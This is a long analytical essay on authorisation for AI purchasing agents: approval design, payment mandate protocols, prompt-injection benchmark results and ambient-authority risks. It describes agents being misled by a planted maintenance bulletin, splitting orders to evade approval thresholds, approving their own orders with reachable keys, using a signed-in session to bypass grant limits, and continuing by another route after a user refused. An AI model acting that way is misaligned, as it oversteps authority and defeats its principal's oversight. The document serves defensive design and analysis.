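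*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (2026), an individual draft on shared budgets, counts an operation as spent if it may already have taken effect. Zhu and Wang's rule for lost replies is similar.

The agent can lose contact too. If it sends the order again and receives only "already used" in reply, it may treat the order as failed and ask Dana for a new approval. She might well give it, and the manufacturer would then get the pumps twice without anyone breaking R10. The supplier can prevent this by including the original order's number and status in the refusal.

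### What Dana saw and what she understood

An approval is only as good as what the approver saw. Reece separates three facts that are easy to run together:

| Fact | Possible evidence | Can a signature prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which text and order the approval was bound to | A signature over hashes of both | Yes |
| Whether the device displayed that text | A statement from the device | Only that the device made the statement |
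| Whether Dana understood it | None that a supplier can check | No |

The approval should cover the text shown to the person as well as the order. Suppose malicious software shows Dana an order for the main plant while the phone signs one for a warehouse. If the signature covers only the order, the supplier has no record of what the screen was supposed to show. Thallapelly (2026), in a draft that defines an approval token called OASNT, argues that a system that checks only the operation will accept one that an attacker substituted after the approval. In OASNT, a key in the device's secure hardware signs a hash of the action and a hash of the text as the device rendered it.

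The same token carries the device's own assessment of whether anyone has tampered with its software. This is some evidence that the text reached the screen, but the supplier has to trust the device's report about itself. Reece allows, but does not require, implementations to use this assessment to establish that the text was displayed, and warns that a supplier that checks only the binding cannot tell whether the text ever appeared on Dana's screen.

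Dominic Forrest of iProov, a biometrics company, told a conference that a valid passkey or password does not show whether a person or an agent gave the approval, Biometric Update reported. An agent that held Dana's credentials could approve its own orders. iProov has released open-source software that also checks for a live face. The company sells face verification, so it has an interest in this solution, but the problem is real. Even a live face shows only that Dana was present, and she may not have been paying attention to what she approved.

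### Approval fatigue

People approved things without reading them long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval design, cites research from 2012 in which few users paid attention to permission screens or understood them, and research from 2010 in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Agents make informed approval even harder, because the information a person needs may not be in the action they are asked to approve. For example, Dana could not tell from the order for 40 pumps that the plant already has 60.

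Recent studies of agent users find the same habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people answered questions about their use of agents before trying two kinds of permission prompt on nine tasks. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample was small and recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. The figures are also self-reported, and people do not usually exaggerate their own carelessness.

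*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the user needed to know. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file. Because the study analysed reports of problems, it cannot show how often approval works.

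Better approval prompts may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of existing designs, found that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the prompt offered suitable limits. This result is useful for writing permission grants, but it doesn't show that people judged individual actions better.

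The other remedy is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that only one approach, interrupting the user just for risky actions, was said to combine low fatigue with high security, and that no product had adopted it by May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code already had a similar feature, Auto Mode, in which the model decides whether to ask the user. But a model can misjudge the risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had allowed.

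R10 leaves the choice to whoever writes the grant, so the threshold matters. With a €20,000 total, the supplier can accept at most six orders above €3,000, so Dana would approve at most six purchases in the week. If she had to approve every order from a sub-agent that placed 12 an hour, she would get a prompt every five minutes. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST has warned against this kind of "consent exhaustion". The studies above mostly concern files, commands and messages on people's own computers, so a buyer may not treat six large orders so casually. But they are a good reason not to set the threshold as low as €100.

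The agent could also avoid the threshold by splitting the €4,800 order into two of €2,400, neither of which would need approval. It would not have to be malicious to do this. One of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. R10 does not address splitting, because the supplier checks each action separately. Dana could instead require approval once unapproved orders together passed €3,000 in a day, and the supplier would then have to keep a running total.

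### Exact approval in AP2 and Verifiable Intent

Two payment protocols specify how a person approves an exact purchase. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and maintains, is still a version 0.1 draft.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed permission a mandate. When the user is present, the merchant first signs the final checkout, including items and prices. The user then sees and approves the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. The resulting mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can use them for a different checkout.

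This would be easier for the supplier than converting between two descriptions of an order, because everyone hashes a document the supplier wrote. The software still has to write its data consistently, and UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires a standard format for this in *AP2 Mandates*.

When the user is absent, AP2 works more like Dana's ordinary grant. The user signs an open mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular purchase within those limits. No person approves that purchase, so this mode would not satisfy R10 for a marked action.

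Dana could combine the two, with an open mandate for orders up to €3,000 and direct approval above that. With a single agent, this would come close to meeting R10. But version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it has no rule to stop a sub-agent's grant from dropping the approval requirement. AP2 is similar to R10 in how it handles unfamiliar limits. Under its *Agent Authorization*, a limit that the verifier doesn't recognise counts as failed.

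Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) makes a similar division: the user either confirms the final purchase, in a credential that lasts about 15 minutes, or sets limits that last between one and 30 days. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that the merchant gets enough information to judge whether to ask for more confirmation of purchases within those limits. Under R10, the grant determines whether more confirmation is required, and the merchant cannot choose to skip it.

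*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on attacks against AP2, slightly undersells Verifiable Intent by describing it as proof for settling disputes and not as prevention. According to Mastercard, verifiers check the amount, payee and merchant when the purchase happens. But the product's name, brand, colour and size are only for information, so an agent could still buy the wrong pumps from the right merchant at the right price.

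Enforcing a limit across several purchases requires more than checking each one separately. EMVCo, which maintains specifications for card payments, has proposed shared "Intent Services" where payment companies could register and look up what a consumer authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a $300 monthly grocery budget, which a fourth purchase might exceed even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. A shared service could also catch the split order. However, the check would depend on that service when the order arrives, which R10 rules out for checking an approval.

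AP2 and Verifiable Intent have both been contributed to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it was forming a working group on agent authentication and starting work on payments by agents. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is handing over ownership of AP2 and that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two protocols as initial contributions that its members will evaluate and develop, so neither is a FIDO standard yet.

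### Who has to stop a second use

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that early AP2 did not require a verifier to reject a mandate that had already been used. The eBay team built a verifier with two extra checks. It compares the purchase with the task, agent and merchant named in the mandate, and it records a one-time number so that the mandate cannot be reused.

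In simulated attacks, the new verifier stopped every attempt to reuse or redirect a mandate. A verifier with only AP2's basic checks stopped none, which was close to inevitable because it was built without the checks that would have caught those attacks. The more useful findings are that each check stops attacks that the other misses, and that verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, so enforcing single use takes little time, at least in a simulation.

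Lan and colleagues' verifier compares the details before it uses up the one-time number, so Dana's misaddressed order would leave the approval intact. But the verifier uses up the number before it passes the order to the supplier, and the published procedure has no step to restore it. If the supplier then refused the order because it had run out of pumps, Dana's approval would be lost, which R10 forbids.

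Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against reuse, but it makes the agent responsible for much of the enforcement. Once an agent has used an open mandate, it must not use it again unless it receives a signed receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. Under AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the companies that process the payment "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. It is odd to rely on the agent here, because the same document assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. R10 gives the duty to the relying party, because that party loses if the agent misuses a mandate.

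Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed version 0.2 and catalogued 48 threats, rating eight of them high in at least one way of deploying the protocol. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They treat single use and faithful display as security requirements that a deployment can fail to meet. They also found that an attacker may not need to forge or reuse anything, because catalogue entries, tool results and messages between agents shape a purchase before anyone signs it, and AP2's signatures do not cover them. If planted text leads Dana's agent to propose the wrong pumps, Dana may approve that order, and the supplier will be right to accept it.

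## When an agent misuses permission it holds

Dana approves only orders above €3,000. Below that, the supplier decides alone, and it checks only permission. An agent can still do harm within its granted scope if planted text misleads it or it makes a mistake. Reece leaves this problem, misuse within granted scope, to others.

### An order with nothing wrong in it

Suppose the sub-agent's job is to reorder a pump seal when the plant runs low. Someone posts a fake maintenance bulletin online, claiming that these seals are failing early and telling purchasing agents to order replacements at once. The sub-agent finds the bulletin while looking up the seal's specifications and orders 200 seals at €6 each, although the plant already has plenty.

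| | An order the plant needs | The order the bulletin caused |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Sub-agent's key, valid | Sub-agent's key, valid |
| Principal | Dana | Dana |
| Action and part | Order the seal | Order the seal |
| Amount | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Time | Within the hour | Within the hour |
| Reason | Stock is low | A fake bulletin |

The supplier can check every row except the last. When an order arrives, the supplier has only the signed request, the grants, the list of withdrawals, Dana's entitlements and the running total. If these are identical for a needed order and a needless one, any rule based on them that refuses the needless order will also refuse the needed one.

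Asking the agent to state its reason would not help much. A misled agent would write "urgent replacement of failing seals", because that is what it has concluded.

Surapani and colleagues say a second graph is missing. The first graph records who gave authority to whom, as in Dana's delegation chain. The second would record where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. They want a service to consult both graphs before it acts, so that it can check whether the content behind a request was allowed to trigger it. Dana's supplier has only the first graph, because the bulletin reached the sub-agent through another company's systems.

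The supplier may not even want the second. If it had posted the bulletin itself, its ordering system could still perform every check correctly, and the supplier would make the sale.

### What the limits still achieve

The sub-agent keeps placing orders of €1,200 each. The supplier accepts the first eight, which total €9,600, but refuses a ninth because it would bring the total to €10,800 and the grant allows only €10,000. The limit didn't prevent the misuse, but it stopped the loss from growing.

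The manufacturer's exposure is slightly more than €9,600, because the sub-agent could still spend the remaining €400 of its total. The exposure is larger if the purchasing agent reads the same bulletin, because that agent could make new grants for more seals until the orders reached Dana's own limit of €20,000. The total Dana chooses therefore determines how much the manufacturer can lose to a misled agent.

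This works because the harm and the grant are both measured in money, which isn't true of many grants. For example, an agent with permission to read a customer database and send email can do all its damage with one permitted message, so a limit of 50 messages a day would hardly matter.

Reece distinguishes correct use, misuse within the granted scope, and action by another route, and says the ten requirements apply to the first two. They limit misuse only by setting a boundary. The protection this gives depends on which quantities the grant limits, and none of the ten requires that a grant be able to express a total, a number of orders or a rate.

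### Turning misuse into a violation

A narrower grant can make some misuse detectable. As before, A(g) is the set of actions that grant g allows. Write W for the actions the principal would actually want. Then

- A(g) \ W, the actions that are allowed but unwanted, is the room for misuse;
- W \ A(g), the actions that are wanted but not allowed, is useful work the agent cannot do.

Narrowing the grant shrinks the first set and usually enlarges the second. Here are four versions of the sub-agent's one-hour grant:

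| What the grant allows | Most the bulletin can cost | What the sub-agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| One part number, up to €1,200 per order and €10,000 in total | €10,000 | Nothing |
| The same limits, but at most two orders | €2,400 | Restocking quickly after a big job |
| One named order line: 200 seals at up to €6 each, once | €1,200, or nothing if the plant needs them | Rounding up to a full box, accepting a price rise, buying a substitute |
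| The same line, valid only with a signed low-stock notice from the manufacturer | Nothing, if the stock record is right | Buying ahead of a known shortage |

With the third grant, a second order for 200 seals fails because the first has used up the order line. The supplier still cannot see the bulletin, but its effect now shows up as an ordinary breach of a limit. The refusal also gives Dana something to investigate, whereas eight accepted orders would have looked like normal activity on a busy morning.

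An ideal grant would allow exactly W, but nobody can write it in advance, because an agent's later steps depend on what it finds along the way. The first grant has to leave room for that, as Zhou and Zhang point out. If Dana specifies the part, quantity, price and date, she has done the buyer's job herself and the agent only fills in the form.

The order line also has to come from a source the bulletin cannot influence, such as the manufacturer's stock system or Dana. If the purchasing agent writes it after reading the bulletin, the narrow grant will list exactly the seals the attacker wanted. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Conseca that applies this idea by deriving an agent's restrictions only from context that someone has designated as trusted.

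### How often planted instructions succeed

The risk that an agent will be misled matters less if it is tiny, and it has fallen quickly for the best models. Most of the detailed figures come from system cards, the testing reports that developers publish with new models.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Gray Swan had run public competitions in which people tried to mislead agents with planted text. It selected 1,804 attacks from the entries that worked across several models and set them in 37 scenarios involving coding, calling tools and operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeded if the agent took a harmful and irreversible action, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

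| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | – | 9.2% |

Most of the other models had attack success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Fable 5.1's failures were mostly in scenarios where it operated a screen. No attack succeeded in the scenarios where it called tools, which are the closest match to Dana's sub-agent.

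These are fixed attacks, and a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. It practised on the same scenarios that it later attacked, and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, since a real attacker would not know the target so well and would risk detection by trying so often. A separate browser test used attacks developed against an older Claude model. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1, first without and then with Anthropic's extra defences against injection:

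| Test | Without extra defences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a screen, 14 scenarios, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

With the defences on, the strongest attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios.

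Anthropic's safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, including about 64% of those in the last coding test. Every successful attack in that test came through the older model, and none worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The coding figure therefore describes the product that customers use, but is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

Anthropic's models have quickly become more resistant to planted instructions. In May, its browser agent running on Opus 4.8 followed such instructions in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the next model, Opus 5, resisted every attack across 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. Anthropic's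 *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant still.

Comparisons between developers are much less reliable. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 97.13% against instructions planted in outside content. If that is the share of attacks resisted, about one in 35 succeeded. But the test was OpenAI's own, so the score should not be compared with Gray Swan's. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services.

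Even a single benchmark changes over time. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) records that in July, the attack success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test was 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September it was 4.8%, after the reported test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The role of Anthropic's classifiers had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole difference.

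Some older tests have become too easy to be informative. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained a model to find new attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has a reason to find weaknesses, but that does not invalidate a successful attack.

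For Dana, a rate near 0.1% is reassuring as long as her agent is the only target. But the bulletin is on the public web, so a thousand purchasing agents could read it, and at 0.1% each, it would mislead one of them on average. The outcomes may also be far from independent, because many of the agents will run on the same model, and text that misleads one may mislead the rest. The supplier might then notice that dozens of plants have suddenly run out of the same seal, a pattern no single customer could see.

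### Mistakes without an attacker

The sub-agent could order the wrong quantity even without an injection. It might read a stock level of 1,600 as 160, or order 200 boxes of seals when the plant needs 200 seals. A low injection rate doesn't show how often it makes such errors.

There is less evidence on agents' mistakes than on attacks, partly because a mistake is harder to define than a successful attack. According to Anthropic's card, the model behind Fable 5.1 invents inputs and falsely reports finishing a task less often than earlier Claude models, and it ignores explicit constraints less often than the Claude models already released. But it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. An agent that believes a claim such as "Dana has already agreed to this" may use the rest of its permissions on that basis.

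Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* describes the newer model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. But bigger models can still show poor judgement. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the November system card on "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, where the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature of only shallow relevance. The exercise did not involve purchasing, but it shows a very capable model making the sort of error that a permission check would not detect.

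None of this shows how often agents place mistaken orders, and the rate would depend heavily on the job. A manufacturer could measure its own rate. If Dana's agents placed 2,000 orders a month and one in 200 was mistaken, she would have about ten to sort out each month.

Since no attacker is involved, most of the remedies are those already used for human error. The supplier can query an order that is ten times the customer's usual quantity, or accept returns. Reece's requirements do not prevent either, because a valid grant shows that the manufacturer permits an order, but the supplier does not have to fill it.

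### Defences that follow the data

Filters and training make injection less likely to succeed. Other defences are designed to prevent injection from causing certain actions at all, by tracking where each piece of data came from.

The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the agent's work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code one step at a time:

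1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads outside content.
2. The second model reads outside content and extracts values from it, such as a price. It cannot call any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy.

Suppose Dana asks the agent to keep 500 seals in stock. The program reads the stock level, subtracts it from 500, finds the price in the catalogue, and orders the difference. The bulletin cannot add a step, because the program was complete before anything read the bulletin. If the program did take a quantity from a web page, the label would show this, and a policy that accepts quantities only from the stock system would block the order whether or not the model recognised the attack.

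The protection is only as good as the policy and the labels, and no amount of engineering will let it catch every false claim in a source the agent is meant to follow. Suppose Dana instead asks the agent to read the maintenance bulletins and order whatever parts they call for. A bulletin containing a plausible lie about failing seals could then trigger an order without any hidden instruction. The interpreter can check that the bulletin came from an approved website but cannot tell whether it is true.

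Zhou and Zhang clearly distinguish supplying information from having the authority to approve an action. A retrieved document can supply facts, and a trusted directory can supply evidence of who the right recipient is, but neither gains the right to approve anything by doing so. It is hard to let content influence a decision without giving it authority, but the agent needs to do this because one that could not act on anything it read would be safe from injection but of little use.

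Later systems use parts of this idea. Microsoft's FIDES also controls information flow, using fixed rules to block planted instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes several more. ToolFence checks where sensitive values in a tool call came from and whether the call is within a budget, which would address both the bulletin's quantity and the total. VIGIL checks the order of events and the movement of values across a series of calls. Prudentia labels data so that the agent can plan around restrictions and ask the user for approval less often. Checks across several calls work only if the monitor observes every call, which is harder when the calls pass through three companies.

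In Dana's case, the company that runs the sub-agent would have to operate a defence of this kind. It could send the supplier a signed statement that the quantity came from the manufacturer's stock system. The supplier could verify the signature but would still have to trust the company that the statement was true, which it was trying to avoid. It would be better for the stock system to sign the quantity, as in the last of the four grants above. The supplier could then check the source directly and wouldn't need to know how the agent works.

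### The case for leaving misuse out

There is a strong practical argument for Reece's exclusion. A tester can give a supplier's software a grant that exceeds the one before it, and the software either refuses the order or fails the test. The result doesn't depend on which model the agent uses. If a standard also covered reasoning, a failure could come from the permission check, the model, the filters or the wording of the task, and the tester would have to work out which.

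No test can rule out bad reasoning either. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in 110 browser scenarios with its defences on. If attacks actually succeeded in 2.7% of similar scenarios, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.973¹¹⁰) of seeing none succeed in 110 independent ones. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of more than one in 40, and new kinds of attack could raise that rate. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

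A pass mark for robustness would also depend on the attacker. On the same 40 coding scenarios, without the extra defences, Gray Swan's earlier attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. If a standard required a rate below 5%, the model would have passed against the earlier attacker and failed against the stronger one, though both results appear in the same system card. A pass mark set in an RFC could also go out of date, because a published RFC never changes and attackers and models change every few weeks.

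### The case against

Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way of bypassing authorisation, not as a separate problem. They class it as a variety of the confused deputy, because the agent uses the user's authority to act on untrusted content. On this view, nobody entitled to instruct the sub-agent asked for those seals, so the order was unauthorised and an authorisation standard ought to cover it.

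The disagreement is partly about what "authorised" means. For Reece, an order is authorised if it falls within a valid grant. Surapani and colleagues also require it to trace back to something a person actually delegated. Their meaning is closer to what Dana would say on finding eight crates of seals. But a standard for suppliers has to start with Reece's, because a supplier can check it using the information it receives.

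The more serious objection is that a buyer who hears that a product meets all ten requirements could easily believe that orders from agents are now safe. Much of the standard is designed to stop forgery, but misuse is far more likely. In a sound implementation, forging a signature is practically impossible, while measured rates for misleading an agent range from under 0.1% to over 50%, and agents also make ordinary mistakes. The manufacturer and the supplier care about whether the right parts arrive, and a dispute over €9,600 costs them the same whatever its cause.

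The exclusion seems right on balance, but Reece could do more about misuse without giving up testability. The list could require grants to support totals, counts, rates and named order lines, so that a principal can set a tight boundary. It could also require a service to accept a signed source for a value such as a quantity. A tester could check both with ordinary valid and invalid orders, without judging whether a model reasons well.

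Zhou and Zhang similarly suggest evaluating agents on both what they did in a test and what unauthorised effects remained possible. An agent that behaved perfectly all week while holding a €10,000 grant for seals nobody needed would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### Certificates of good behaviour

The Box Commons proposed to NIST a certificate of safe behaviour, so that suppliers who cannot judge an agent's reasoning themselves could rely on someone else to do it. An auditor would test an agent and issue a signed credential, which would expire after a set time and which the certifier could withdraw after an incident. Agents with higher grades would need human approval less often.

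The Box Commons starts from the premise that an agent can prove its identity, stay within its authority, log everything and still do serious harm. Reece would accept this. The Box Commons is a trade association, still being formed, that is developing such credentials, so it would gain if services had to demand them.

One difficulty is deciding what the certificate covers. The Box Commons would tie it to a particular model version, set of instructions, tools and safety controls, and a change to any of them could require a new assessment. That is sensible, but reassessments could be frequent, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within the same month. An auditor certifying the Fable 5.1 coding agent would also have had to cover Opus 4.8, because the older model answered most of the requests in the hardest test.

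Some of what the certificate would attest to is better specified in the grant. The Box Commons gives an example in which planted text causes a customer-service agent to attempt a financial transaction, and proposes that certified categories of action should block this. A grant limited to customer service would already block it, and the supplier could verify the grant without trusting an auditor. A certificate could still add evidence about how the agent behaves within the permitted category, which is also the hardest thing to test.

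Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a more modest certificate. They ask who should decide whether an agent may operate a person's account on a platform. If the platform decides, it can block agents to protect its business, so users and developers invest too little in agents. If the user decides, the agent's developer has too little reason to prevent harm to others. Their compromise protects an agent's access if the agent meets verifiable requirements, including explicit authorisation, a way to withdraw it, audit records and compliance with rate limits. In their simulations this compromise does better than either extreme, though they chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from real disputes.

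The Box Commons certificate would give a supplier a new reason to refuse an agent with a valid grant, while Zhang and Xu's would stop a platform from turning down a certified agent merely for being automated. A supplier that had to accept certified agents would want to be sure who pays when one of them orders 1,600 unwanted seals.

Insurers may have more use for behavioural certificates than suppliers do. According to the Box Commons, the insurer Armilla AI already requires independent verification of a model's performance and robustness before it issues cover. An insurer can work with an imperfect score because it needs only the average loss over many agents, whereas a supplier has to decide whether to accept a single €1,200 order. If a certified agent had a 1% chance of being misled during a one-hour grant, and would then spend the full €10,000, the expected loss would be €100 per grant,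 which an insurer can include in its premium.

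## When an agent has other ways to get access

The €10,000 ceiling in the insurer's calculation holds only if the sub-agent has no other way to place an order. The same is true of every limit Dana sets. Suppose the purchasing agent works in a browser on Dana's laptop, where she is still signed in to the supplier's website. It can send an order with its grant or fill in the website's order form as Dana.

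An agent's conveyed authority is the permission it presents with a request. Its ambient authority is any access it has by other means, such as Dana's password or a saved session. All ten of Reece's requirements assume that the agent can take the actions they cover only by using conveyed authority.

As before, A(gₙ) is the set of actions that the last grant allows, and E(p) is the set that the principal is entitled to take. Write B for the actions open to the agent through ambient authority. Altogether, the agent can take any action in

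(A(gₙ) ∩ E(p)) ∪ B,

where ∪ means "in either set". If the agent can sign in as Dana, B is the same as E(p), and the whole expression reduces to E(p). The grant no longer limits anything. If Dana's own account allows orders of up to €25,000, the agent can place one for €25,000, although its grant stops at €5,000 and Dana wants to approve anything above €3,000. It can also keep ordering after she withdraws the grant, because withdrawing a grant does not end her session on the website.

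### What the supplier can see

Reece distinguishes three cases, which look like this from the supplier's side:

| | Proper use of the grant | Misuse within the grant | Action by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | An agent orders €1,200 of seals that the plant needs | A fake bulletin makes it order the same seals needlessly | It orders €8,000 of pumps on the website as Dana |
| What the supplier receives | Valid grants and a signed order | Valid grants and a signed order | An order from Dana's signed-in account |
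| What the supplier can establish | The grant allows the order | The grant allows the order | Someone used Dana's account |
| Do the grant's limits apply? | Yes | Yes | No |

The supplier cannot tell the first two cases apart, but its checks cap the loss in both. In the third, the supplier has no grant to check, and the order looks like one Dana placed herself.

A single order can also involve two routes of access. Suppose the agent attaches its grant to a €2,000 order that it sends from Dana's signed-in browser. The website accepts the order because of the session, and the supplier files the grant with it. An auditor later finds a valid grant that covers the amount and concludes that the limits worked. But the grant shows only what the agent presented, and the website would have accepted a €20,000 order through the same session. Reece therefore wants testers to report "indeterminate" on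 whether the grant governed the action if they cannot rule out other routes.

The Internet-Draft from which Reece takes the third case, *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), sets out a more general rule. A protocol has to identify and check each claim separately, even when one credential supports several. For example, Dana's password supports the claim that the order comes from her account, but it is weak evidence that she is the one at the keyboard.

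### When the agent can act as the approver

Reece singles out R10, the human-approval requirement, as especially dependent on the assumption that the agent has no other way to get access. If the agent could operate the phone that signs Dana's approvals, or had a copy of the phone's key, it could approve the €4,800 order for pumps itself. The supplier would find a valid signature over the exact order, from a key it trusts, and no record that the approval had been used before.

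All of these checks would pass because they test the key, which produces the same signature whoever uses it. Reece concludes that if an agent runs with the principal's own credentials, no evidence can establish that the approver was someone other than the agent. The approval key therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as on a phone it has no connection to. A password saved in the agent's browser would not meet this requirement.

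### Where the idea comes from

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without choosing which of its permissions to use. The term comes from work on capability-based security, a way of designing computer systems so that programs start with no access and receive each permission explicitly. In Hardy's compiler story, the classic example, the user supplied only the billing file's name, and the operating system automatically applied the compiler's own right to write there.

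Advocates of capabilities argue that systems go wrong when they separate naming a resource from having the right to use it. A program with permissions from two sources then cannot specify which one it is using. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. Hardy proposed that the user give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one on, and the compiler would keep a separate capability for writing its statistics.

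Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) compares two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp a b` gives `cp` two file names, so `cp` needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < a > b`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes only those to `cat`, which needs no other access. But Unix still runs `cat` with all the user's permissions, so a malicious version could read everything the user can.

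Dana's agent is like that second program. Its grant is effectively a capability, but the signed-in browser also lets it do everything else she can do. The designer of an operating system can remove those extra permissions because every request passes through one system. Here, the manufacturer controls the laptop and the supplier controls the website, so neither can close both routes alone.

### How often people share their credentials

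In its August 2026 post, NIST calls it a "common pattern" for people to give agents their personal and work credentials, but gives no percentage. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure for shared API keys, but that is a different problem.

A good figure for how often people share passwords with agents would be hard to obtain, because a service cannot count shared passwords it does not recognise. Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Charles Schwab, a large broker, blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to its chief executive, Rick Wurster. That is a small number for a broker of its size, but it includes only the attempts that Schwab detected.

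NIST says people share credentials with agents because it is fast and convenient, and because many developers prefer to work locally. It warns that this will continue unless the secure way to connect an agent is also easy.

### Amazon and Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse, fill in forms and shop, on 8 September 2026. Amazon blocked it less than two weeks later (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Muse users who tried to shop there saw a warning that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

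Amazon says that Meta never asked for access, and that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* quotes Amazon's description of Muse as an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* reports that before blocking Muse, Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's site voluntarily, and Meta declined.

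Meta says that passwords go into secure storage so that Muse can "use them without seeing them" (launch announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends online. Meta (2026) also says that Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as purchases.

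Both accounts could be accurate, because they concern different risks. Hiding the password from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues also require, keeps the model from revealing it in response to planted text. But Muse can still use the password, so it has its user's full access. Muse asks its user to confirm a purchase, but Amazon would receive an ordinary order with no evidence that anyone had confirmed it.

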